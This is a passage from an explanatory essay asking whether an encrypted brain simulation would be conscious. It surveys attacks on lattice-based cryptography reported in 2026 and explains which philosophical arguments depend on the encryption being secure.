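| Learning with errors, random table | Barely subexponential in some cases | No improvement in Anthropic's results |
| Ring-LWE and Module-LWE | Slightly subexponential in some cases, useless at practical sizes | Quasi-polynomial in some cases, with impossible costs at the sizes of current standards |

At least one of the attacks announced in 2026 failed. In July, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected with lattices. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three other researchers proved in August that the algorithm can't solve that problem, even with a better analysis.

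A scheme can also fail even when the problem it relies on is hard. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find flaws in eight published constructions, several of them based on lattices, in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*. In every case, the fault was in what the designers had built on the hard problem. One scheme, for example, leaked information about its noise each time it accepted or rejected a ciphertext. An encrypted brain whose key is in another galaxy wouldn't have that leak, since nobody decrypts anything, but its software could have other leaks.

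On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards. The weaknesses probably don't affect lattice-based FHE either.

### Which arguments need secure encryption

If somebody found a fast quantum attack on every FHE scheme, Taylor's tenth step would fail, because her observer has a quantum computer and could work out from the ciphertexts and public data what the encrypted person is thinking. Gottesman's example would fail too, because a quantum computer could read the secret emails from outside, and Alice wouldn't learn anything by entering the encryption that others couldn't efficiently find out. A slightly subexponential attack wouldn't affect either argument.

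Other arguments would change by degrees. If weights include a penalty for searching, an attack that takes 2⁴⁰ steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes, would reduce the penalty for encryption from 128 bits to 40. This would raise the encrypted person's weight from 3 × 10⁻³⁹ to about 10⁻¹². Kosoy's conclusion that Alice should expect no experiences would also be in doubt, since Alice could work out how the ciphertexts depend on her program. The worry about minds that nobody could ever find would largely disappear, at least for anyone who had the machine's public data.

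Much of the debate, however, requires only an unfamiliar encoding, even one that is easy to break. Wegloop and Vach's example uses keys that anyone can recover, and Stoica's relabelings of a logic gate involve no secrets. Suppose a simulated person remembers a toothache from a year when the simulation ran encrypted. It is just as hard to say whether anyone felt the toothache, or whether the hidden bits are the machine's own states, if the encryption is weak. According to integrated information theory and biological naturalism, even an unencrypted simulation would not be conscious, so breaking the encryption would make no difference.

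The security of the encryption matters most to people who think a mind exists only if somebody could efficiently find the mapping. For them, whether an encrypted brain is conscious depends on unsolved problems in mathematics. If two machines simulated the same person, one encrypted with Ring-LWE and the other with a random table, and only Ring-LWE had an efficient attack, then on this view only the first machine would have a mind. The simulated brain activity would be the same in both, and the relevant difference would be that the Ring-LWE table consists of shifted copies of a single row. Finding the attack wouldn't create the mind, because the algorithm would have worked all along. But until someone found an attack or proved that none exists, even someone who completely understood brains and computers couldn't tell whether the machine was conscious.
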